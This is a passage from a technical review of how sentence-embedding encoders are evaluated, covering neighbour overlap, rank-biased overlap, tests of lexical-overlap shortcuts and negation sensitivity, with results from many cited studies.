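Tau works well for a short, fixed list of candidates, but it is a poor way to compare nearest neighbours in a large corpus because it gives every pair of candidates the same weight. Eight million sentences form about 32 trillion pairs, and only about one in 80,000 includes any of a query's 50 nearest neighbours. Two rankings could have none of their top 50 in common and still get a tau close to 1 if they had everything else in the same order. Tau also needs the same candidates in both rankings, so a program that keeps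 only the top of each list can't calculate it directly.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids both problems. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give it as

$$\text{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}A_d\,p^{d}$$

where A_d is the neighbour overlap at k = d. RBO is thus a weighted average of the overlaps at k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of p at each step. The number p, called the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the overlap at k = 1 gets half of the total weight. At p = 0.9 it gets a tenth, and the overlaps from k = 1 to k = 10 together get about 65%.

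When a list stops at a certain depth, the usual estimate assumes that the overlap stays at its last known value. The measures for the dog and the man then come out as follows:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.33 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.38 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.86 |

The last figure is high mainly because 81% of its weight falls on depths of three or more, where two lists of the same three sentences can't differ. An RBO score is hard to interpret without its p, which should suit the number of neighbours somebody will actually read. That number should be small compared with the number of candidates.

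Ties also complicate the comparison. Averaged word vectors give the same score to any two sentences made of the same words. Exact-match methods produce many more ties, because the Jaccard index can take only a few values for short sentences and every candidate that shares no words with the query gets 0. Software often breaks ties by an arbitrary rule such as document number. Corsi and Urbano point out that this puts tied items in the same order in both lists, which inflates their agreement. In their comparisons of real search-engine results, breaking ties at random and breaking them by document number generally gave different RBO scores, and in 10% of cases the difference was large enough to show in the two decimal places people normally report.

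Some versions of RBO handle ties explicitly. One averages over all possible orders of the tied items, so three candidates tied for ranks 4 to 6 each count as two-thirds present at depth 5. Another corrects for the information lost to ties, following a statistical tradition meant for cases where neither ranking is the reference. This version fits the present comparison because the ranking by averaged word vectors is a control rather than a correct answer.

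### Reading the disagreements

At k = 2, the dog-and-man candidates illustrate the three cases a reader will meet. The reversed sentence A appears in both lists. C, in which the dog merely sits by the man, appears only in the word-vector list, and the paraphrase B appears only in the encoder's list.

Candidates that both methods rank high usually repeat the query's words or use closely related ones. If a candidate ranks high only by word vectors, the encoder has ranked it lower despite the matching words. That lower rank may be correct, as with C, or the encoder may have missed a good match. Candidates that rank high only by the encoder are the most likely to show something it has learned about whole sentences, but they may also share only a trivial feature with the query, such as length or format.

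It helps to look up each candidate's exact rank in the other list. With a cut-off of 50, a sentence at rank 3 by the encoder counts as a disagreement whether it is at rank 51 or rank 500,000 by word vectors, but in the first case the two methods nearly agree.

Lin and Smith printed an example with a query about British house prices. The country's biggest mortgage lender says that they fell 3.6 percent in September, but analysts don't believe that the market is so weak. All 21 encoders had the same sentence among their five nearest neighbours, an almost identical report of the same news. Removing exact duplicates had evidently not removed this kind of near-copy. The paper also lists sentences that one encoder ranked highly and no other encoder had in its top 50. Four of them were about the following:

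| Method | Rank | Subject of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 12 | Australia's central bank keeps its interest rate at 3.75 percent, surprising analysts |
| Averaged fastText vectors built from pieces of words | 6 | Sweden's economy will grow by just 3.6 percent |
| BERT's opening marker, after further training | 2 | Japanese consumer prices fall again, though the pressure may be easing |
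| Mean of BERT's token vectors, after further training | 5 | German machinery orders are down 3 percent, but foreign demand is improving |

All four sentences are about economic news, and none is about houses. The Swedish sentence repeats the exact figure from the query, and the Australian one repeats "percent" and "analysts". The two BERT neighbours, like the query, each report a fall and then qualify it with "but" or "though". BERT may have detected this sentence structure, which an average of word vectors can represent only through the presence of such words. Even so, most readers looking for news about house prices would find the BERT neighbours no more useful than the others. A neighbour that only a trained model finds can show what the model responds to, even if it isn't a better match.

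### The 2019 comparison of 21 encoders

Besides the eight averages of word vectors, Lin and Smith tested tf-idf, three versions of ELMo, four of BERT, two of the language model GPT, InferSent, and two versions of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. ELMo is a recurrent network that gives each word a vector that depends on its context, and Lin and Smith averaged these vectors. InferSent learned its sentence vectors from sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. All of these methods date from 2019 or earlier.

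For each of the 210 pairs of encoders, they calculated the neighbour overlap at k = 50 on five samples of 100 queries and averaged the results. The values ran from 0.04 to 0.62:

| Pair | Overlap | Shared neighbours out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of all pairs | 0.62 | 31 |
| Two ELMo models of the same size, different training text | 0.55 | 27–28 |
| Two fastText averages built from pieces of words | 0.52 | 26 |
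| Two ELMo models of different sizes, same training text | 0.42 | 21 |
| InferSent and the averaging methods closest to it | 0.2–0.3 | 10–15 |
| The two Universal Sentence Encoders | 0.24 | 12 |
| Lowest of all pairs | 0.04 | 2 |

Even two shared neighbours out of 50 are far more than chance would produce among 8 million sentences. No two encoders shared more than about 31, even when they differed only in number of dimensions or training text. In the control, an overlap of 0.3 (15 neighbours) between an encoder and averaged word vectors is therefore about half the highest agreement in the experiment.

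The averages of word vectors generally agreed well with one another, which suggests the control does not depend too heavily on the choice between word2vec and GloVe. The exception was fastText with vectors built partly from pieces of words, whose averages overlapped much less with the other methods, including fastText without the pieces. Their neighbours also repeated fewer of the query's words, probably because words with similar spellings had similar vectors and could stand in for exact matches.

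Tf-idf's rankings had little in common with those of any other method, even the averaged word vectors. Its neighbours had an average token overlap of 0.43 with the query, by far the highest of any method. In a large corpus, searching for repeated words therefore produces quite different lists from searching for related words, even though the two scores have nearly the same formula.

InferSent was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which depends on word order and negation, yet its neighbours agreed most with those of averaging methods. Lin and Smith did not find this wholly surprising, because InferSent had started from GloVe vectors. That starting point may explain some of the agreement. The two Universal Sentence Encoders had fairly distinct neighbours and agreed most with each other, although one is a transformer and the other averages word vectors before passing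 them through a small network. Their shared training tasks seem to have shaped their neighbours more than the difference in design did.

BERT's opening marker and GPT's last token had low overlap with almost every other method. Averaging each model's token vectors gave results closer to the other methods, especially ELMo. Lin and Smith expected that training BERT further on sentence pairs would also bring the marker's vector closer to the others, but its overlap with other encoders fell even lower.

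The neighbours that most encoders agreed on tended to share many words with the query, as in the house-price example. This observation came from reading the lists, and the paper gives no figure for it.

### How stable the overlaps were

To test whether the choice of k affected which encoders looked similar, Lin and Smith repeated the calculation for every multiple of 5 from 5 to 50 and ranked the pairs of encoders by overlap each time. The rankings were almost the same, with an average Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between two rankings, from −1 to 1) of 0.996 and a minimum of 0.986. The overlaps themselves may still change with k, so overlaps from studies that use different values of k are not directly comparable.

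The choice of queries made little difference either. Across the five samples, the standard deviation of a pair's overlap ranged from 0.005 to 0.019 and averaged 0.011. The order of the pairs was also nearly the same in each sample, with an average correlation of 0.994.

These figures are averages over 100 queries. If the queries are independent, such an average varies about a tenth as much as the result for one query, so the overlap for a single query must have a standard deviation of around 0.11, or five to six neighbours out of 50. Overlaps of 0.2 for one query and 0.4 for another are well within the normal range for the same two encoders. A table of eight or nine queries, like those from 2015 and 2018, is too small to measure agreement with any precision, though it can still provide examples.

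### Searching for a known paraphrase

Overlap doesn't show which of two encoders has the better neighbours, so Lin and Smith tested this with 75 pairs of news sentences that people had rated as close in meaning, at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose only pairs with a word overlap below 0.6, such as "Arkansas Supreme Court strikes down execution law" and "Arkansas justices strike down death penalty". They used the first sentence of each pair as the query, hid the second among the 8 million news sentences, and checked where each encoder ranked it.

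The main score was the mean reciprocal rank. A paraphrase in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2 and in tenth place as 1/10, and the score is the average over all 75. The table shows nine of the 21 methods:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Paraphrase ranked first | Paraphrase in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, trained on the most text | 0.910 | 67 | 70 |
| InferSent | 0.799 | 55 | 64 |
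| Averaged word2vec vectors | 0.760 | 52 | 64 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder (transformer) | 0.759 | 54 | 60 |
| BERT, mean of token vectors | 0.674 | 47 | 55 |
| Tf-idf | 0.672 | 45 | 55 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors, as used by InferSent | 0.601 | 42 | 49 |
| BERT, opening marker | 0.450 | 27 | 42 |
| BERT, opening marker after further training | 0.302 | 19 | 27 |

Averaged word2vec vectors did about as well as the Universal Sentence Encoder, ranking 52 of the 75 paraphrases ahead of every other sentence in the corpus. Even tf-idf ranked 45 first, although the pairs were meant to have limited word overlap. The overlap limit of 0.6 still allows many shared words, and in news text a shared name such as "Arkansas" may be enough to rule out most other candidates.

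InferSent's result depends on which word vectors serve as the control. InferSent ranked 13 more paraphrases first than an average of the GloVe vectors it started from, which is good evidence that its training added something. It ranked only three more first than averaged word2vec vectors did, and both put the same number in the top five. ELMo clearly beat both controls.

The fine-tuned BERT marker was one of the clearest outliers by neighbour overlap, and it also came last in this test. An encoder's ranking can therefore differ from the word-vector ranking because the encoder is worse, rather than because it captures more meaning. *Sentence-BERT*, published the same year, addressed this weakness.

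### Tf-idf and a transformer on research abstracts

In *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design*, Gleicher, Leppenan and Bai (2024) compared neighbours to find out how often two lists of similar papers coincide. The tool they had built for exploring collections of research abstracts shows these lists side by side. One list uses tf-idf, with common words and word endings removed. The other uses Specter, a transformer trained using citations between papers.

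Across 5,237 abstracts on data visualisation, on average 4.77 of an abstract's ten nearest neighbours by tf-idf were among its 100 nearest by Specter. That is about 25 times what chance would give, but more than half of the tf-idf neighbours fell outside the closest 2% of the collection in Specter's ranking.

On average, 0.47 of tf-idf's top ten appeared in Specter's first two places, and none ever appeared in first place. Gleicher and colleagues took this to mean that Specter's nearest neighbour is never among tf-idf's top ten. But it would be strange for the second neighbour to appear there almost half the time and the first never. More likely, the program counted each abstract as its own nearest neighbour in Specter's list. If so, Specter's true nearest neighbour is among tf-idf's top ten in about 47% of cases, and the two methods agree more at the top than the paper reports.

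Although the two rankings overlapped little, Specter's neighbours shared about as many words with the query as the neighbours chosen by averaged word vectors did, and in both lists lower-ranked neighbours shared fewer. Many papers on one subject probably share a fair amount of vocabulary with the query, so the two methods can choose different ones.

All twelve researchers who used the tool consulted both lists. Many observed that tf-idf tended to find papers with the same specific details, while Specter found papers on the same general theme. One roboticist looked up a paper about an algorithm for controlling robot arms. Nearly all the tf-idf neighbours used similar methods on the same problem. Specter's neighbours covered possible applications, such as grasping objects and operating robots remotely. Both kinds of neighbour were useful, which an overlap score could not have shown.

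### Overlap between newer encoders

Later studies have mostly compared encoders with one another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 encoders on five document collections, with 25 queries for each, and compared the top ten results by the Jaccard index. Even the most similar encoders scored just above 0.6, and most pairs scored below 0.5. The closest match to OpenAI's largest embedding model at the time scored about 0.6 on the smaller collections, or roughly seven or eight shared results out of ten. On the largest collection, with 171,000 documents, it scored only 0.18, or about three out of ten.

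Scores were generally lower on the two larger collections. A larger collection has more documents with nearly equal scores that could fill the same ten places, though the collections also differed in subject. Caspari and colleagues also found that the similarities between encoders varied a great deal at small values of k. The 2019 results were stable, but they came from five samples of 100 queries, and an average over 25 queries is much noisier.

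The paper also reports a measure that compares the similarities between all the texts in a collection at once. It was high for most pairs of encoders, even those with few top results in common. As with Kendall's tau, agreement across the whole collection is weak evidence that the nearest neighbours agree.

Two encoders can have different nearest neighbours even when their benchmark scores are nearly the same. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a language model and a version of it with extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and turned both into encoders by the same contrastive training. The encoders scored 46.19 and 46.25 on a multilingual benchmark, but the Jaccard index of their ten nearest neighbours was only 0.47, or about six shared neighbours out of ten. For another pair of related models, which differed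 by supervised training instead, the index was 0.07. These comparisons used the vectors of single tokens, averaged over all layers, so the numbers don't carry over to sentence vectors. But they suggest measuring the encoder's overlap with a closely related encoder as well as with averaged word vectors. If the two encoders share only six of their ten nearest neighbours, we could hardly expect averaged word vectors to match more.

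Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did use word vectors as a baseline, but for single words. They compared eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns, using the vectors from the models' internal layers. The table gives the average neighbour overlap between these vectors and three others:

| Compared with | k = 5 | k = 200 |
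|---|---|---|
| FastText word vectors | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Combined similarities from the other seven models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Chance | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The language models agreed with one another far more than with fastText. They have therefore learned something in common about these nouns that fixed word vectors do not capture, or at least do not express through the same neighbours. BERT, also a transformer, agreed with them no more than fastText did. Overlap rose slightly from k = 5 to k = 200, but the overlap expected by chance rose by almost as much. These results concern individual words, and combining words into sentences may increase or reduce the difference.

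A variation on the measure needs only one encoder. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its translation, and counts how many of the ten nearest neighbours of one are also neighbours of the other. Across 25 current encoders, the rank correlation between this overlap and benchmark scores was between 0.89 and 0.97 for translations and 0.89 for a set of science questions and answers.

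For pairs of contradictory statements, there was little or no correlation, with values from −0.23 to 0.39 in four languages. There were only 90 such pairs, but a more basic reason may be that a statement and its contradiction are about the same thing and often use the same words. They can therefore have the same neighbours whether or not the encoder represents the contradiction.

If labels exist, they can help judge the neighbours on which two methods disagree. Yoo used citations to sort scientific papers into sub-fields and narrower research agendas within them. For four encoders, including current models from Google and Alibaba, 45% to 52% of the ten nearest neighbours came from the same sub-field as the query, but only 15% to 21% came from the same agenda. Yoo also ran 80 searches for specific agendas and checked the top result. The best encoder found a paper on the right agenda in 50.6%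 of cases, and BM25, which only matches words, did so in 39.3%.

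## Shared words as a shortcut, and the tests for it

An encoder's nearest neighbours often repeat words from the query, which is fine in most text because sentences that mean the same thing usually share words. In the 2019 search for known paraphrases, tf-idf ranked most of them first just by matching words. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, also note that simple measures of lexical overlap estimate similarity in meaning reasonably well. An encoder that gives weight to shared words is therefore using good evidence, but for some sentences that evidence is misleading.

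### When shared words become a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that usually goes with the intended property, so that a model relying on it fails when the two come apart. Here the property is similarity of meaning and the cue is lexical overlap. Suppose a query q has two candidates, p and d. Candidate p is closer to the query in meaning, but d, the distractor, shares more words with it. An encoder that follows the words against the meaning ranks d first:

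$$\text{overlap}(q,d)>\text{overlap}(q,p)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(q,d)>\cos(q,p)$$

If the correct candidate, p, is closer in meaning to the query and also shares more words with it than the wrong candidate, d, then ranking p first doesn't show whether the encoder used meaning or shared words. A single mistake is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because the encoder may prefer d for an unrelated reason. The evidence is stronger if mistakes become much more common when d shares more words with the query than p does.

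The table applies the definition to four cases. The numbers are Jaccard indices with the query, counting all words.

| Case | Query | Different meaning | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake. | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake. (1.00) | The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon. (0.55) |
| Negation | Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity | The query with "not" added (0.88) | Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity (0.50) |
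| Changed attribute | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes | People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes (0.80) | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes. (0.43) |
| No shared content words | eager beaver | impatient rodent (0) | hardworking person (0) |

In the role reversal, the query and the distractor contain exactly the same words, so averaged word vectors give them a similarity of 1. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar pair, in which two tennis players swap places as winner and loser of a final. Scoring by shared words wrongly labels the two sentences as similar. The pair comes from a version of PAWS, a 2019 dataset. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) recounts that models failed on the PAWS pairs with similar wording but different meanings until they were trained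 on such pairs.

The polar bear example comes from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), which tested it on nine encoders. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, yet eight encoders scored the negated sentence higher, and the ninth scored the two equally. This is a mistake if the goal is to find sentences that agree with the query, but it matters little if the goal is to find sentences on the same topic, since both candidates are about polar bears and obesity.

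In the pizza box example, the paraphrase keeps the adjective "open" and rewords much of the rest, while the distractor changes only that word, and with it the meaning. The averaged word vector may change only slightly, because opposites such as "open" and "closed" occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar vectors.

The "eager beaver" example is from *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024). Neither candidate shares a word with the query, so exact matching can't choose between them. But "impatient" is related to "eager", and "rodent" to "beaver", so averaged word vectors would probably choose the wrong one. Related words can therefore be a shortcut too, one the Jaccard index would not detect. He, Garcia and colleagues tested widely used models with fixed and context-dependent vectors, and concluded that neither kind yet represented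 idiomatic meaning accurately.

### The triplet test

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, turned such cases into a score. Each test item is a triplet of a query q, a paraphrase p and a distractor d. The encoder succeeds if the query and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Over a set D of triplets, the success rate is

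$$\text{SR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,p,d)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\cos(q,p)>\max\{\cos(q,d),\cos(p,d)\}\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Rizwan and colleagues state the condition in terms of distances between vectors scaled to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos, so the closest pair is also the pair with the highest cosine similarity.

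Random vectors would succeed about a third of the time, because each of the three pairs is equally likely to be the closest. A rate well below a third therefore means that something regularly brings the distractor closer, since insensitivity to the change in meaning can't by itself explain it. With triplets like these, the most likely cause is the shared words.

Averaged word vectors fail on every triplet whose distractor uses exactly the same words as the query, as in the example of the dog and the man. It is worth running the averages on a whole set of triplets to see how many have a distractor that is closer to the query in its words but further from it in meaning than the correct match.

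Earlier work also tested models on sentences that break the usual link between words and meaning. Rizwan and colleagues cite HANS, a 2019 test for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models that scored well on ordinary examples often relied on shared words and failed when shared words pointed to the wrong answer.

### Swapped and replaced words in captions

Dumpala and colleagues built SugarCrepe++, a dataset of 4,757 triplets of photo captions. An earlier dataset had paired each correct caption with a wrong one in nearly the same words, and they used a language model, Mistral 7B, to write a second correct caption with different wording. Another instance of the model checked the result, and two experts corrected the remaining errors.

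There are five kinds of wrong caption. Some swap two objects, such as the spoon and the cupcake. Some move an attribute from one object to another, so that brown water from a hydrant becomes water from a brown hydrant. The others replace an object ("wall" with "ceiling"), an attribute ("open" with "closed") or a relation ("inside" with "outside").

The table shows the success rates, in percent, of four text encoders available in 2024, using the same criterion as the triplet test. For comparison, four graduate students picked out the wrong caption in samples of 150 triplets each.

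| Encoder | Objects swapped | Attributes swapped | Object replaced | Attribute replaced | Relation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (6 layers) | 14 | 23 | 94 | 65 | 64 |
| GTE-base | 17 | 23 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Sentence-T5-xl | 47 | 49 | 91 | 75 | 75 |
| E5-Mistral-7b | 33 | 38 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| People | 97 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 97 |

MiniLM and GTE-base succeeded on swapped objects only about half as often as random vectors would, so they evidently tended to rank the distractor above the correct sentence. GTE-base still got 17% of these triplets right, while averaged word vectors would get almost none, so it had learned something about word order in training.

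The results were very different when an object was replaced instead of swapped, with all four encoders getting at least 91% of the triplets right. Replacing an object removes a word of the query, while a swap keeps them all, but the distractor still shares far more words with the query than the paraphrase does. In the caption with the wall and the ceiling, the distractor has a Jaccard index of 0.83 with the query and the paraphrase only 0.41. High lexical overlap alone was therefore not enough to make the encoders fail when a noun had changed. They could get these triplets right by giving nouns a large weight, which helps with a new object but not with two objects that trade places.

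Larger models did not always do better. E5-Mistral-7b, with 7 billion parameters, is nearly six times as large as Sentence-T5-xl, and did better than it on replaced words but worse on swaps. BGE-small, with about a third of the parameters of BERT's base version, came within five points of E5-Mistral-7b on replaced relations. When Dumpala and colleagues explicitly instructed one encoder, Instructor, to encode meaning, its average over the five kinds rose only from 59.4% to 60.4%.

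More recent evidence on whether better encoders depend less on shared words is also mixed. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) studied searches for classical Arabic poems and measured how closely an encoder's success followed changes in the words shared by the query and the poem. On one of two datasets, this link was weaker for more capable encoders, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between capability and the strength of the link. The other dataset showed no clear relationship between the two, and both results are based on about nine encoders.

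### Newer models, layer by layer

Rizwan and colleagues applied the triplet test to every layer of several large models, treating each layer as a separate encoder. They tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models built to produce sentence vectors, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding, which is based on Gemma 3. For each layer, they computed sentence vectors both by mean pooling and from the last token.

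Besides SugarCrepe++, the tests used 5,000 items from CounterFact, a collection of unfinished factual statements, which gave 125,000 triplets. In one triplet, the query is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from".

In the pretrained and instruction-trained models, mean pooling generally did better than using the last token, most clearly on CounterFact. With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, and only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. The two versions of a model gave almost the same results through about the first half of the layers, after which the instruction-trained version improved faster. This suggests that instruction training mainly changes the later layers and preserves much of what the model learned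 about words during pretraining. On SugarCrepe++, failures remained common even in the layers near the top.

The two embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, but word counting also solves the example about Justin Fleming. The paraphrase shares "Justin", "Fleming" and "was" with the query, for a Jaccard index of 0.43, while the distractor shares only "originally" and "from", for 0.25. Idf weights would widen the gap, since names are rare. If many CounterFact items have this form, an encoder can succeed by matching names, and the distractor seldom shares more words with the query than the paraphrase does. Rizwan and colleagues likewise attribute the high scores partly to the dataset's structure, in which the distractor differs in a small and very local way.

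On SugarCrepe++, the embedding models did best when the distractor changed the main object of the caption. They did poorly when it changed only attributes, such as colour or size, or only relations, such as who does what or where things are. The 2024 encoders had shown broadly the same pattern, and it persisted after two more years of progress.

Rizwan and colleagues suggest that contrastive training favours whatever difference is easiest to detect. In a batch of unrelated texts, most of those that an encoder must separate from the query are about other people and things. Names and nouns are usually enough to distinguish them, so the training does little to make the encoder learn who does what in a sentence.

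### The middle layers

If an encoder confuses sentences because they share words, one might expect the confusion to be worst in the layers that preserve the words best. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with token-identity probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, here to recover which token each vector started from. For a token's vector **h** at a given layer, the probe computes

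$$\mathbf{z}=W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$$

and chooses the token whose input vector has the highest cosine similarity to **z**. Only W and **b** change during training, while the model itself stays fixed. High accuracy means that a simple linear calculation can recover the word from that layer.

Accuracy at recovering individual words was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and dropped again near the end. Overlap errors, in which the model confused sentences that shared words, peaked in the same middle layers.

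Part of the explanation may be that the middle layers were also poor at representing meaning. Scores on several kinds of MTEB task, including search and sentence similarity, fell or stalled at about the same depth. Two captions that differ in one word enter the model as almost the same sequence of vectors, and they will stay close unless some layer separates them. They can stay close even when a probe can't read the words from the layer's vectors. On this account, errors peak in the middle layers because the vectors lose detail about the words before they gain enough information about the sentence.

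Rizwan and colleagues point out that the probes show what information a classifier can recover, but don't establish what causes the errors. A linear probe also misses information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The choice of layer matters for anyone reading neighbour lists, since the best scores usually came from one of the last few layers, though not always the very last.

The same paper shows how shared words can distort BERTScore, a widely used measure of text quality that compares context-dependent token vectors one by one. For each of 500 news articles, a language model wrote a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which measures how likely a language model is to generate the text, did so in 20%. Matching tokens individually favours a text built from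 the article's own words, so these results don't apply directly to encoders that produce one vector per sentence.

### Is negation easy or hard?

The research on negation seems contradictory at first. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) found that negation was the easiest of four changes for encoders to detect. Its benchmark starts with an English sentence and its translation into another language. A program converts the English sentence into a graph of its meaning, makes one change and generates a new sentence. For example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" becomes "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The encoder succeeds if the translation is closer to the original than to the altered copy, which would happen half the time by chance.

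The other changes swap the roles of two participants, replace a word with its opposite, or replace it with a broader term, such as "penguin" with "bird". The table gives success rates for five of the 17 encoders on sentences translated into 200 languages:

| Encoder | Negation | Roles swapped | Opposite | Broader term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 0.945 | 0.882 | 0.904 | 0.889 |
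| LaBSE | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.884 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.880 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.871 | 0.765 | 0.798 | 0.775 |
| Nomic-embed-text-v2 | 0.788 | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.837 |

Negation was the easiest change for 15 of the 17 encoders on this set, all except LaBSE and Nomic. On a second set, which included longer texts, negation's average lead over opposites and broader terms shrank to about one percentage point. Larger encoders again did not always do better. Qwen3-Embedding-8B came sixth overall, well behind LaBSE, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. LaBSE was trained to find translations, and its training examples included wrong answers chosen to be similar to the right ones, which may have taught it to notice small differences.

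The scores for swapped roles look far better than those on SugarCrepe++, but some swaps changed more than the roles. In one example, a sentence about a team looking for an effect of tidal forces became one in which "the tide looks at" effects and the team forces dark matter "to darken". Michail and colleagues accept such sentences as valid tests because the meaning has changed, but many of the words have changed too, which gives an encoder more clues than a pure reversal would.

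Cao's results on negation are much less favourable. Cao took pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity and added a negated copy of the first sentence to each pair. When the pair was rated above 0.8 out of 1, eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer to the first sentence than the negated copy in 77% of cases on average. When the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated copy was closer slightly more than half the time. Adding "not" therefore changed the encoders' output about as much as a modest difference in content did.

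The two studies differ in what the negated sentence competes against. In ALEE, both English sentences are compared with a translation, which usually shares few words with either. Lexical overlap therefore gives the negated copy no advantage, and the encoder only has to detect a change. In Cao's test, the negated copy shares nearly all its words with the query, while the correct answer is worded differently. The encoder must give "not" more weight than several reworded phrases combined. This task is harder and closer to what happens in a list of nearest neighbours. Natural reversals repeat more words than natural restatements do, so, as Frias argues, a test must balance word overlap between the two to separate wording from meaning.

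Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a test whose questions each have three candidate sentences that combine negations and opposites. Some correct answers contain both, since "not" and an opposite word can cancel out. Random guessing would get 33% right. Two older encoders averaged 33% and the eight newer ones averaged 59%. The best of three encoders built on large language models, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%.

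The vectors already contained much of the missing information. Cao identified the positions in the vectors that contributed more to cosine similarity between paraphrases than between a sentence and its negated copy, and gave those positions more weight. With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, this raised the eight encoders' average score from 59% to 74% without changing the encoders. A neighbour list based on ordinary cosine similarity can therefore understate how much information about negation an encoder's vectors contain.

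### Noisy copies and negated copies

Another way to keep lexical overlap from favouring either candidate is to make the same number of changes to both. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted a single word into each sentence, either an article such as "a" or "the" to make a noisy copy, or "not" (or the Dutch equivalents) to make a negated copy. An encoder that represents meaning should keep the noisy copy closer than the negated copy to the original.

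They plotted the cosine similarities between originals and copies as two curves, one for each kind of copy, and called the result Concept Separation Curves. The area shared by the two curves ranges from 0, when they don't overlap, to 1, when they coincide. The table gives this area for three of the six collections of text. In the table, FastText means averaged word vectors in the collection's language.

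| Method | Dutch skill descriptions | English survey questions | English web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (a Dutch model) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Tf-idf | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| FastText | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

GroNLP separated the two kinds of copy almost perfectly on short Dutch phrases but not in English. LaBSE did best on both English collections. The shared area was usually larger for longer sentences, where one extra word has less effect.

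The FastText result shows why the shared area is not enough without the curves. On the Dutch skill descriptions, its shared area was 0.67, which suggests some separation, but in the wrong direction, because the negated copies were closer to the originals than the noisy copies were. Adding a word to an average moves the result towards that word's vector, and the size of the movement does not depend on whether the word reverses the sentence's meaning.

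The results for MPNet need more caution. Many copies had a similarity near −1 to the original, whether the added word was an article or "not". Keuren and colleagues concluded that the model reacts mainly to the positions of words, but the program may also have produced the vectors incorrectly. In Cao's study, similarities from all-mpnet-base-v2, a sentence encoder built on MPNet, had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, which would be hard to achieve if one extra article could reverse a vector. Inserting words at random is also a weakness, because it made many sentences ungrammatical, and a misplaced "not" may not negate anything.

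Tf-idf did better than FastText and MPNet on all three collections, although it has no information about what "not" means. A likely reason is that articles are very common and so have low idf weights, while "not" is rarer and changes the vector more. A method can therefore separate negated copies from noisy ones using word frequencies alone.

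## What agreement with the word-vector ranking proves

Suppose an encoder's nearest neighbours turn out to be mostly the ones that averaged word vectors would pick. It is tempting to conclude that the encoder relies on a shortcut and has learned little about sentences. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The word-vector ranking uses only which words occur in a sentence.
2. The model ranking agrees with it.
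3. The two agree because training taught the encoder to use the same information.
4. Using that information is a shortcut.

Neighbour overlap can show that the rankings agree. It can't show why they agree, or whether the encoder is wrong to use the words.

### What word vectors add to word matching

The word-vector ranking uses only which words occur, but the vectors are learned from text. An encoder that agrees with this ranking may therefore have learned the same relations between words as the vectors, rather than only matching strings.

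Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Paraphrastic Similarity from Parallel Translations*, measured how much the learned vectors add. They gave each three-character string a vector of 300 random numbers and averaged these vectors over each sentence. Two random vectors of that length are almost at right angles (their cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√300, or 0.06), so the averages reflect little except which strings two sentences share. For comparison, they trained such vectors on a million pairs of translated film subtitles. The table gives correlations with human similarity ratings, times 100:

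| Sentence pairs | Random vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
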